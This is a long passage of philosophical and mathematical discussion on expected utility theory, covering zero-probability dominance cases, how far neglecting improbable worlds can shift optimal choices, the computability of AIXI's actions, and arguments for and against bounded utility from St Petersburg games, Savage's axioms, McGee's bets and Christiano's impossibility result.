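In real life, mistakes and engine failures have positive probabilities, however small, but some possible events have a probability of exactly zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the chance that the first n tosses all land heads is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an endless run of heads has probability zero. Every other infinite sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero, yet one of these sequences will occur.

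Kosonen discusses a case from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Prospect A sends the agent to heaven if every coin toss lands heads, and prospect B sends the agent to hell if every coin toss lands heads. Otherwise, nothing happens. A is better than B in one possible world and the same in all the others, so A is the better prospect by *statewise dominance*. But if heaven and hell have finite utilities, the prospects have the same expected utility, because the only world in which they differ has probability zero.

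Hájek, following Kenny Easwaran, argues that there is no conflict here because expected utility theory does not require indifference when expected utilities tie. On this view, the agent is free to break the tie on some other basis, such as dominance. Kosonen replies that this is incompatible with the standard axioms of expected utility theory, specifically the continuity axiom, which also excludes infinite utilities.

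Her proof uses three prospects, with utility equal to money:

| Prospect | Every toss lands heads (probability 0) | Any other result (probability 1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | $10 | $0 | 0 |
| B* | $1 | $0 | 0 |
| C | −$10 | −$10 | −10 |

By dominance, A* is better than B*, and B* is better than C. Continuity, in the form Kosonen uses, then requires that for some p below 1, a mixture of A* with probability p and C with probability 1 − p is better than B*. But the expected utility of the mixture is −10(1 − p), which is below zero for every such p. No mixture is better than B*, because the nonzero chance of losing $10 outweighs a gain that has no chance of happening.

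Some philosophers hold that an endless run of heads has an infinitesimal probability, i, rather than zero. Kosonen points out that if infinitesimals only break ties, continuity still fails. A* is then worth 10i and B* is worth i, but for any ordinary p below 1 the expected loss from C is far larger than either. Only a weaker form of continuity holds, one that allows p to differ from 1 by an infinitesimal. If the chance of C is i/2, the expected loss from C is 5i, and the mixture is worth almost exactly 5i, which is more than B* is worth.

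One can also restrict dominance to worlds whose probability is neither zero nor infinitesimal. Expected utility theory always satisfies this restricted principle, but the principle gives no reason to prefer A to B. It also doesn't cover an example that Kosonen takes from Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in which an infinitely sharp dart spares a child from malaria if it hits one particular point. Russell suggests that throwing the dart may be better than nothing, even though the chance of hitting the point is zero.

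An agent that maximises expected utility must break such ties when S has a positive probability, because the option that is better in S then has the higher expected utility. When S has probability zero, the options have equal expected utility, so the case for breaking the tie has to rest on dominance. That case seems fairly strong, because an agent that prefers A to B gives up nothing in any possible world and can still rank every pair with unequal expected utilities as before.

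Breaking the tie this way requires giving up the full continuity axiom. Blume and colleagues replace it with a weaker axiom that requires continuity only within each single world, and they still obtain a complete theory of choice. But an agent's preferences then no longer fit on a scale of ordinary numbers. Someone who values that scale more than dominance at probability zero can reasonably treat A and B as equally good.

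## Many options and continuous choices

The perturbation argument compares two options at a time. When there are more, the strength of its guarantee depends on how far the best option leads the second-best. A walker deciding only whether to take an umbrella will seldom face a near-tie. If she can also choose among a thousand routes and leave at any minute of the day, she probably has dozens of plans that are almost equally good.

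Suppose there are finitely many options, and let g be the gap in expected utility between the best option and the next best. If g is greater than 2Rε, rewriting S can't change the choice, because the best option stays ahead of every other option. This holds for any S with probability below g/(2R). If several options tie for best, g is the gap between them and the next best option, and the choice stays among the tied options.

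The number of options does not appear in this condition, even if each option has its own improbable set. A million options could each have a far-fetched result in some set of worlds with probability ε, and together these sets might cover most of what could happen. But changing an option's utilities on its own set changes its expected utility by at most Rε, so the gap between any two options changes by at most 2Rε. Extra options weaken the guarantee because they tend to make g smaller.

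### A million random options

Suppose the expected utilities of n options, leaving S out, are independent and uniformly distributed over the range. The n values divide the range into n + 1 intervals, one of which is the gap between the best two options. By symmetry, each interval has an expected length of R/(n + 1). The probability that the gap between the best two options is larger than Rε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the table, S has a probability of one in a million.

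| Number of options | Expected gap between the best two | Probability that the gap is below Rε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R/3 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000 | about R/1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | about R/1,000,000 | 0.63 |
| 10 million | about R/10,000,000 | 0.99995 |

S almost certainly can't reverse a choice between two options. Among a million options, it usually could if the runner-up's utility in S exceeded the leader's by enough, though most such sets would not reverse the choice. If the options' utilities in S are also random and uniform, S changes the choice among a million options in about one case in seven. (The probability that it makes no difference is the integral of e^(−u²/2) from 0 to 1, or about 0.856.) Even when S changes the choice, an agent that neglects S loses at most a millionth of R.

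The uniform spread is only an illustration. If good options are rare, the best may be much better than the rest. But many real options are slight variations on one good plan, such as leaving at 9:00 or at 9:01, and these have nearly equal expected utilities near the top of the range.

### Infinitely many options

An infinite set may have no smallest gap. Let one option have an expected utility of 1, and let the others have 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first option is best, but for every positive ε, infinitely many others are within 2Rε of it. No ε is safe for the whole set. (Some infinite sets do have a safe ε. If every other option had an expected utility of at most 0.9, g would be at least 0.1.)

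There may also be no best option, even when utility is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should eventually take an action but would always do better to wait one more step. For instance, acting at step n might have a utility of 1 − 1/n, and never acting a utility of 0. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, but acting at any step is worse than acting at the next.

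### A curved peak

In a continuous choice, every option has neighbours that are almost as good, so it makes more sense to ask how far S can move the best option. For example, suppose a forecaster reports a probability x of rain and loses utility equal to the square of the error. The utility is −(1 − x)² if it rains and −x² if it stays dry. These utilities run from −1 to 0, so R = 1 if nothing else matters to the forecaster. When rain and dry weather are equally likely, the expected utility is −(x − 0.5)² − 0.25. The constant −0.25 doesn't affect any comparison, so we can drop it and use −(x − 0.5)², which peaks at x = 0.5.

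More generally, let f(x) be the expected utility of option x on the agent's present guesses about S, and let x* be the best option. Let h(x) be the expected utility after someone rewrites S, and let y be the new best option. Then

f(y) ≥ h(y) − Rε ≥ h(x*) − Rε ≥ f(x*) − 2Rε

The outer two steps hold because rewriting S moves each option's expected utility by at most Rε. The middle step holds because y is best under h. So y was within 2Rε of the best option before the rewriting.

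Now suppose the peak has a curvature of at least m, meaning that the second derivative of f is −m or lower everywhere. Then f falls by at least (m/2)(x − x*)² between x* and x. Since it falls by at most 2Rε between x* and y,

(m/2)(y − x*)² ≤ 2Rε, and hence |y − x*| ≤ 2√(Rε/m)

For −(x − 0.5)², m is 2. With R = 1 and ε = one in a million, the best option moves by at most 2√(0.0000005), or about 0.0014, which is roughly 1,400 times ε. The regret is far smaller, at most 2Rε = 0.000002, because the function is nearly flat near its peak.

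Shifts as large as 0.0014 require an S in which neighbouring options have utilities at opposite ends of the range, and most far-fetched stories aren't like that. If S consists of worlds where a saboteur makes the gauge record rain whatever the weather, the best report rises only from 0.5 to 0.5000005, because two nearly equal reports earn nearly equal penalties in S too. Suppose the utilities in S never change by more than L per unit of x, either before or after the rewriting. The rewriting then changes the slope of f by at most 2Lε. Since that slope grows by at least m for each unit of distance from the peak, the best option moves by at most 2Lε/m, which is proportional to ε rather than to its square root. *Let data talk* (2023), on inferring hidden causes from measurements, uses a lemma by Bonnans and Shapiro with a similar result. The lemma combines a growth condition like the one above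 with limits on how steeply the disturbance varies.

If the utilities in S are erratic enough, rewriting S can also leave the agent without a best option. The argument then applies, with a slightly larger bound, to any option close enough to the highest attainable level. *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (2022) derives the growth condition from a condition on curvature and notes that it also gives stability when options have finitely many dimensions. With infinitely many dimensions, the perturbed problem may have no solution.

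### Flat peaks

The flatter the peak, the further S can move the best option. The table again uses R = 1 and ε = one in a million, with x between 0 and 1.

| Expected utility | Greatest shift of the best option from 0.5 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|
| −\|x − 0.5\| (a sharp point) | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| −(x − 0.5)² | 0.0014 | 0.000002 |
| −(x − 0.5)⁴ | 0.038 | 0.000002 |
| 0 for every x (flat) | 0.5 | 0.000002 |

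All options on the flat peak tie, so an S that slightly favours higher values of x moves the best option to 1, and one that favours lower values moves it to 0. Reducing ε doesn't shorten the jump. Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024), in *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers*, show that any condition that limits the shift to a constant times some power of the size of the disturbance requires the peak to fall away.

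Nearly flat peaks seem to be common. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argue that when experiments pay people for accurate responses on a continuum, fairly large changes in the response barely affect the expected payment. They found this in rules that reward honest probability estimates, such as the forecaster's squared penalty, and remark that others had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". The flatness dismayed experimenters because it gives subjects little reason to respond precisely, but it is reassuring for an agent that neglects S, because its choice can miss the peak without losing much expected utility.

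It is less reassuring to anyone else affected by the choice. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) gives an example in which a leader picks a number x and a follower then picks y between 0 and 1. The follower wants xy to be as large as possible, and the leader wants |x| + y to be as small as possible. The follower's best choice is 1 if x is above zero and 0 if x is below zero, and all options tie if x is exactly zero. Near zero, the follower has almost nothing to gain by choosing well, but choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the leader's total by 1. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader should pick zero. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader has no best choice, because every negative number is worse than another one closer to zero.

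### Berge's maximum theorem

The mathematician Claude Berge proved a general theorem in 1959 about how the best option responds to gradual change. Let t be a quantity that affects the options' expected utilities, such as the probability of S, and that may also affect which options are available. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) states the theorem for the case where expected utility varies continuously with the option and t together, and where the set of available options is compact and varies continuously with t. (A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points.) The highest attainable expected utility then varies continuously with t. A weaker result holds for the best options. If t approaches some value and the best options for each t approach a limit, that limit is a best option at the value t approaches.

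The converse can fail. Suppose expected utility outside S is flat from x = 0.2 to x = 0.8 and much lower elsewhere, and expected utility within S rises with x. For every small enough positive ε, the best option is at or near 0.8. As ε shrinks to zero, the best options approach 0.8, which is also a best option when ε is zero, as the theorem requires. But 0.5 is equally good when ε is zero, and the best options for small positive ε never come near it. If expected utility within S instead rose with x for some ε and fell with x for others, the best option could keep jumping between the two ends as ε shrinks. When only one option is best at the final value of t, the best options must converge to it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but the square-root bound gives one for curved peaks.

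In the waiting example, the theorem does not apply because utility is not continuous. Plans to act later and later approach the plan of never acting, but their utilities approach 1, while never acting has a utility of 0. Other work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. The 2013 paper extends it to sets of options that are not compact, and *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) studies an agent that works with a series of approximations to both the utilities and the available options.

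If the utility function is bounded and S is improbable, the highest attainable expected utility is stable, even without assuming continuity. Changing what happens in S shifts each option's expected utility by at most Rε, so it shifts the highest attainable level by at most Rε too, however many options there are. Two agents who disagree only about what happens in S may therefore choose very different options when those options have nearly equal expected utility, but each will calculate that the other's choice is worse than its own by at most 2Rε.

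This depends on the bound. Kadane and Chuang give an unstable case in which the loss is squared error over the whole real line. The best estimate is then the mean of the agent's probability distribution. Moving a probability of 1/n to the number n raises the mean by about 1, so an agent that keeps its old estimate has an expected loss about 1 higher than necessary. This excess does not shrink as n grows and the new possibility becomes less probable. Confining both the unknown number and the estimate to a fixed finite interval restores stability.

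### Computing the best option

Good options are also easier to compute than best ones. A program can approximate the maximum of a continuous function on an interval by evaluating the function on finer and finer grids. As *Fun with "Analysis I"* (2007) explains, this gives the maximum value to any desired precision but doesn't by itself locate the point where it occurs. The highest grid points converge to that point if there is only one, but if the function has equal peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, they may keep switching between the two. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) gives conditions under which no program can find a best option, or even get within a certain distance of one, for every problem in a class. A method may still converge on each problem, but no program can reliably determine when to stop.

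Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found a similar contrast for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment in an extremely large class and takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factors have a finite sum, so its utility is bounded. No program can compute its actions exactly. Leike and Hutter asked whether they are at least *limit computable*, which means that some program outputs a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may be impossible to tell when it has settled.

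Optimal choices are not computable by default, and ties are one of two reasons. If a program estimates the values of two actions ever more accurately, the estimates will eventually separate unless the values are equal. The program can't distinguish a tie from a difference too small to have shown up yet. An agent that accepts any action within some tolerance δ of the best avoids this problem, because it can estimate each value to within δ/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. Leike and Hutter grade incomputable problems by level, and this tolerance lowers their upper bound on AIXI's difficulty by one level. The tolerance can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

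The other reason is that Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counts rewards only if the environment never ends. Counting all rewards removes that obstacle. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent.

The proof that exact optimality can be harder than near-optimality uses specially built environments. In one of them, the first action earns nothing, and the second earns a reward only if a mathematical statement that is very hard to check is true. The agent must take the first action in a tie, so its choice reveals whether the statement is true. The difficulty comes from this fixed rule for ties, because an agent free to break ties either way could always take the second action and lose nothing. For AIXI, the proven lower limits on difficulty are weaker, and for a finite lifetime they don't establish that exact optimality is harder than near-optimality.

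Near-optimality can be incomputable too. AIXI's prior depends on a choice of reference computer, and Leike and Hutter show that for one such choice, no program can stay within 1/9 of the optimum. The values of the two actions in their proof always differ by at least 1/8, so the difficulty does not come from ties. The agent has to know whether a certain search will ever succeed, and no program can determine this in every case. Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this result depends on the reference computer, whereas exact AIXI is incomputable for all of them.

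*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) handles ties without a tolerance. Its agents compare actions by consulting a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and which sometimes answers at random. When two actions have exactly the same value, the agent chooses between them at random in a way that depends on the oracle. Because both actions are equally good, the strategy is exactly optimal even though the agent never establishes that they are tied.

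## What happens when utility has no bound

If an agent's utility has no upper bound, there is no R to put into the limit Rε, and no other constant can replace it. Rewriting any set of worlds with positive probability, however small, can then reverse any strict preference.

### Rewriting an improbable set

Suppose utility is unbounded above, and that a rewriting may put any outcome in any world. Let a and b be options with finite expected utilities, with a ahead. Let S be any set of worlds with a probability ε above zero. Leave a as it is, and in every world in S replace b's outcome with a single outcome of utility v. If the worlds outside S contribute b₀ to b's expected utility, the new total for b is

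b₀ + εv

This is greater than EU(a) whenever v is greater than (EU(a) − b₀)/ε. That number may be enormous, but it is finite, and an unbounded utility function assigns some outcome a higher value, so b now has the higher expected utility. If utility is unbounded below instead, a bad enough outcome for a in S also makes b's expected utility higher than a's.

In the umbrella example, even if S has a probability of one in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰), it reverses the choice once leaving the umbrella behind has a utility of just over a googol in S.

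Together with the perturbation argument, this leaves no middle ground. If utility is bounded, every strict preference has some ε below which no rewriting can reverse it. If utility is unbounded, no strict preference between options of finite expected utility has one, provided there are sets of worlds with arbitrarily small positive probabilities. (With finitely many worlds, any set less probable than the least probable possible world has a probability of zero, and rewriting it does nothing.)

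The game theorist Robert Aumann thought that nobody could have unbounded utility. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, give his 1977 argument that an agent with unbounded utility would exchange a long and happy life for an arbitrarily small chance of something better, even though it would otherwise lose everything it values. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* objects that the argument counts only against unbounded finite utilities. If a long and happy life has infinite utility, no prize would persuade the agent to gamble it. But such an agent would also refuse the slightest extra risk to its life for any finite benefit, which would rule out most everyday activities.

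### Neglecting an improbable set

Rewriting S can give the options any outcomes there, whereas neglecting S only removes the outcomes they already have. If an option's expected utility is finite, its outcomes must become improbable fast enough, as they get more extreme, for the sum to converge. This limits how much a low-probability set can contribute.

To see this, choose a tolerance δ. Because the sum converges, there is some level M such that the worlds where the option's utility is above M or below −M contribute less than δ/2 in total, even if every contribution is counted as positive. Take any set S of worlds with probability below δ/(2M). Its worlds with utilities between −M and M contribute less than M × δ/(2M) = δ/2, and its other worlds also contribute less than δ/2, so S contributes less than δ in total.

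For two options with a gap of G, setting δ to G/2 for each guarantees that neglecting S leaves the same option ahead. The safe ε now depends on M, which depends on the two options. With bounded utility, any set with a probability below G/R is safe to neglect for any two options with a gap of G.

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example. Each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit of utility to an agent, and the agent believes that the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its utility is unbounded, but its expected utility is only 2. The worlds with more than 20 planets have a total probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and they contribute

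22 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00002

No other set of worlds with that probability contributes more, because these are the agent's best worlds. Ignoring them changes the total by about one part in 100,000. But if each contained ten million planets, their contribution would rise to about 9.5.

The agent's expected utility also stays finite after improbable evidence. If the agent learned that the universe had more than 20 planets, its expected utility would be 22. The commenter argues that most problems with unbounded utility disappear for agents like this one. Another participant replied that the agent needs very strange beliefs, which penalise large numbers. The objection has some force because the result depends on how fast the probabilities fall. If the probability of n planets were proportional to 1/n², the expected number of planets would be infinite, and the worlds with more than a billion planets would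 contribute an infinite amount by themselves.

### The St Petersburg game with and without a cap

Very unlikely outcomes also dominate the expected utility of the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible length of the game contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. Games of more than 20 tosses have a total probability of only 2⁻²⁰, but without their contribution the expected utility would be 20.

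Neglecting a smaller set of worlds still leaves out an infinite amount of expected utility. If an agent ignores only the worlds where the game lasts more than 1,000 tosses, it values the game at 1,000 and prefers a sure prize of 1,001. An agent that includes every world prefers the game to any sure prize.

If no prize can be larger than 2³⁰, the first 30 possible lengths still contribute 1 each. Longer games have a total probability of 2⁻³⁰ and pay 2³⁰, so they contribute 1 more, and the game is worth 31. Worlds with more than 20 tosses contribute 11 of that. The table gives the same calculation for other caps, with utilities running from 0 to the cap.

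| Largest prize (R) | Expected utility of the game | Part from games of more than 20 tosses | Most that these worlds could contribute (Rε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 11 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2²⁰ | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 2³⁰ | 31 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 101 | 81 | about 10²⁴ |
| No cap | Infinite | Infinite | No limit |

Sprenger and Heesen say most people would not pay more than $25 to play the St. Petersburg game. Suppose utility equals money and the largest prize is 2³⁰ dollars, or a little over a billion. The game is then worth $31, so the player should pay $25 to play. If the player neglects games of more than 20 tosses, it is worth only $20, and the player should refuse. Those longer games have a total probability of about one in a million, yet including them changes the choice even though utility is bounded.

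This is consistent with the perturbation argument, which guarantees the choice only if the lead outside S is greater than Rε. Here refusing leads by 5 and Rε is 1,024, so R would have to be below about 5 million for the guarantee to hold. A bound therefore helps only if it keeps R below the lead divided by ε.

### Agents that consider every computable hypothesis

Some agents face the problem in the St Petersburg game even if nobody offers them that artificial gamble. Two theorems by the mathematician Peter de Blanc show this for artificial agents like AIXI, which give a positive probability to every computable hypothesis about their environment. The first, proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), is that when the environment maps numbers to numbers, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only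 if it is bounded.

The second theorem covers an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), a hypothesis is a function that gives the agent's next perception in response to its actions so far. The theorem requires a computable function that gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each computable hypothesis. It also requires that utility dep
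 on the infinite sequence of perceptions, and that a program can find, for any level of utility, a finite sequence that guarantees at least that much. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The proof uses hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Given a numbered list of all computer programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, excluding programs that never stop. B is closely related to the Busy Beaver numbers, and it exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n.

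Each program that stops defines a hypothesis about the environment. Under that hypothesis, the environment runs the program, takes its output N, searches for a sequence of perceptions worth at least N, and shows it to the agent. This procedure is computable, so there is a computable upper limit on 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability. But for the programs that output the record numbers B(n), N exceeds every computable limit infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility of at least 1 divided by their probability, so their utility times their probability is at least 1. The expected-utility sum contains infinitely many such terms, so it can't converge.

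More evidence doesn't help the agent, because after any finite number of observations some extravagant hypotheses still fit everything observed, and updating never makes those hypotheses less probable than they were at the start. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a quicker argument for the result. A short program can describe a St Petersburg game whose prizes are worth more and more to this particular agent, so an agent that gives every program some probability must give some to being in that game.

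One way to avoid this result is to consider fewer hypotheses. Another is to let utility depend on more than perceptions. The theorem then no longer applies, though expected utilities might still diverge. De Blanc regards the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions as perhaps the most questionable in the proof, because it is like supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families. A third way is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence of perceptions. If program number i has a weight of about 2⁻ⁱ, expected utility is then finite, because a program's length grows only as the logarithm of its number.

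The simplest way out, as de Blanc says, is to bound the utility function. If the agent then drops hypotheses with a total weight of τ and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, each policy's expected utility changes by at most Rτ. If hypothesis i has a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, the first 20 hypotheses determine every policy's expected utility to within a millionth of R. With an unbounded utility function of the kind in the theorem, the first 20 hypotheses, or even the first 20 billion, give no information about the total.

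Even with a bound, there may be no best policy, as in the earlier example of the agent that always does better to wait. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalises AIXI to other utility functions and requires them to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Continuity roughly means events far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function must be bounded.

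### Savage's seventh axiom

The theorems about universal agents depend on what the agent believes. Other arguments aim to show that any rational agent must have bounded utility, whatever it believes. The oldest comes from Savage's axioms, which imply a bound without mentioning one. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) states the theorem that an agent satisfying these axioms maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function.

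According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage's first six axioms are enough to give a utility function for options with finitely many possible outcomes. The seventh axiom, P7, extends this function to all other options. Under P7, for any two options f and g, if every outcome of g is preferable to f as a whole, then g is preferable to f. If f as a whole is preferable to every outcome of g, then g can't be preferable to f.

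The argument for a bound has four premises besides unbounded utility:

1. The agent ranks all conceivable options, including those that assign different outcomes to infinitely many sets of worlds with positive probability.
2. The ranking is complete and transitive, so that any two options are comparable.
3. Improving an option's outcome on a set of positive probability, and leaving the rest alone, makes the option better.
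4. P7 holds.

Let f be the St Petersburg game. If utility is unbounded, the prizes f requires exist, and by the first premise the agent has to rank f. Let x be any sure outcome. A version of the game that pays nothing after toss n has finitely many outcomes and is worth n, so it is better than x when n is large enough. The full game is at least as good as this version, so f is better than every sure outcome.

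Let g be the same game with a slightly better prize for heads on the first toss. By the third premise, g is better than f. But each prize in g is a sure outcome once won, so f is better than every one of them, and by P7 g can't be better than f. This is a contradiction, so either utility is bounded or at least one premise is false.

Many people reject the first premise. *Great Expectations. Part I* calls it "a rather strong assumption", and *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound to this premise combined with the infinitely many sets of positive probability. If the agent ranks only options with finite expected utilities, it no longer has to rank f and g, and the contradiction disappears. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) extends Savage's theorem in this way, using a condition called truncation-continuity.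 Roughly, the condition requires that a strict preference still hold when the options' utilities are cut off at a sufficiently extreme level. The result covers, for example, a normally distributed gain, which has no largest possible value but has a finite average.

*An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* instead drops completeness, the requirement that an agent rank every pair of options. This allows the agent to have unbounded utility.

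One could reply that P7 is more plausible than unbounded utility, so a rational agent should keep the axiom and accept the bound. *Utility need not be bounded* objects that preferring Savage's axioms because they imply a bound is circular without some other reason to believe in the bound. This seems right, but P7 is also appealing in its own right. Without a bound, f is better than anything it can pay, so the player would give back whatever he won for another turn. Someone who thinks a theory of rational choice should cover all conceivable gambles has a good reason to avoid this, but someone who thinks it need cover only gambles with finite expected utilities can leave f out.

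### McGee's infinite series of bets

The philosopher Vann McGee tried to show that an agent with unbounded utility can be led to accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents his argument with a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails. Utility equals money, and each bet is void if neither of its conditions comes true.

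| Bet | Agent loses | Agent gains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The series continues forever, and every bet has a positive expected value. But if tails first comes up on toss 3, for example, the agent gains $21 on the third bet and loses $22 on the fourth. The agent loses a dollar overall regardless of when, or whether, tails comes up.

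The argument requires an agent that regards infinitely many worlds as possible, has unbounded utility and takes every bet with positive expected utility. The casino must also always be able to find a good with as much utility as the next prize requires. As *Trust in Bayes* points out, utility need not be proportional to anything, and no single outcome needs infinite utility.

A bound on utility blocks the argument because it limits how much an improbable set of worlds can contribute to expected utility. The complete series can differ in result from the first n bets only if the first n − 1 tosses all land heads, which has a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. The expected utilities of the two packages therefore differ by at most R × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If every bet in turn raised expected utility, the complete series would be better than not betting. But the complete series loses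 a dollar for certain, so an agent with bounded utility must refuse some bet.

McGee concedes the obvious objection that nobody can make infinitely many bets. In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, he writes that with purely practical interests "we needn't fret over the example", but he would find it surprising if being rational depended on facing only finitely many choices. A finite series of the bets carries no sure loss. The first n bets together have an expected value of 2 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is positive for every n. A finite series can still look unattractive. An agent that takes the first 20 bets almost certainly loses a dollar, in return for about a one-in-a-million chance of winning $3,145,725. But that is an ordinary long shot, and whether to accept it is a different question from whether to avoid a sure loss.

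The agent's beliefs may also keep the bets from arising. The agent that gave a probability of 2⁻ⁿ to there being n planets would not believe a casino that promised 3,069 planets for tails on the tenth toss, because it thinks the chance that at least that many exist is 2⁻³⁰⁶⁸.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the step from "each bet is favourable" to "the whole package is favourable". In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Whatever else she takes, she does better to add one more piece, since a single piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. So she takes them all and is expelled. Reasoning from each piece to the whole fails here because no selection is best. If there were finitely many pieces, some selection would be best and would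 include every piece worth adding, so the reasoning would be sound.

An agent that chooses all its bets at once should therefore compare complete packages. Taking the first 20 bets is better than taking none, which is better than taking them all. No package is best, and some, such as the package of all odd-numbered bets, have no defined expected value. An agent that chooses one bet at a time will take every bet if it can't commit itself to stopping and is certain that its present choice won't influence later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that such an agent can be perfectly rational, and they attribute its loss to its inability to bind itself.

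The apple weakens McGee's case that utility must be bounded. Eve's utility may well be bounded, since there is only one apple and one Garden. A bound would protect an agent from McGee's bets, all but finitely many of which are void in almost every world, but it doesn't protect Eve, whose loss depends on the whole infinite series. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares McGee's argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 and so on. The sum seems infinitely large or infinitely small depending on how one groups the terms, but nobody concludes from this that there is a largest number.

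Arntzenius and colleagues also describe Methuselah, a man who prefers any nonzero chance of living longer to a dollar, provided the extra life is long enough. His preferences seem coherent to them and require unbounded utility. They would prefer a decision theory that can accommodate him.

### Christiano's impossibility result

McGee's agent has a utility function and makes a series of choices. Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from a single gamble, without assuming that the agent has a utility function or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. Three premises are enough:

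1. *Antisymmetry*: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. *Unbounded utilities*: there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. In terms of preferences, the agent would always give up a prize for a fair coin toss between the next prize and nothing. It also prefers an even chance of the first prize to nothing.
3. *Dominance*: if a gamble's result is itself a set of gambles, and one replaces each of them with a better one, the whole becomes better, even if there are infinitely many of them.

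Suppose a gamble gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. We can improve every result by replacing "nothing" with an even chance of the first prize, the first prize with an even chance of the second, and so on. By dominance, the new gamble is better than the old one.

But the new gamble has the same probabilities. Each replacement leads to nothing half the time, so the chance of nothing is again 1/2. The chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of the second is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the same pattern holds for every later prize. The gamble is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

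The proof rearranges only an infinite series of probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the sum. A commenter had worried that it might, because rearranging an infinite series can change its sum.

If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. Under this principle, if every gamble in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Consider a gamble that pays 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the results starting with the first, the pairs average −1/3, −3, and so on, all below zero, so the gamble is worse than getting nothing. But if we leave the first result, 1, on its own and start pairing from the second, the first pair averages 1 and every later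 pair is also above zero, so the gamble is better than getting nothing.

Christiano considers bounding utility by far the easiest solution, but notes that how much someone values extreme outcomes is part of their preferences, which they may not be free to reject. The alternatives are to ignore small probabilities, to stop describing uncertainty with probabilities at all, or to treat infinitely good gambles as incomparable, which conflicts with dominance. Christiano once found abandoning probabilities the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utility, but was more sympathetic to giving up dominance in a later addition to the post.

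The main objection in the comments, like the objection to Savage's first premise, is that the proof assumes the agent has preferences over every possible gamble, including mixtures of infinitely many gambles. One commenter proposed a smaller collection of gambles that contains all finite mixtures of its members and allows the agent to update on any evidence of positive probability, but contains no St Petersburg games. Expected utility theory works for this collection without a bound on utility, as it did for the agent that counted planets. Another commenter would keep the infinite gambles and reject dominance for infinitely many replacements.

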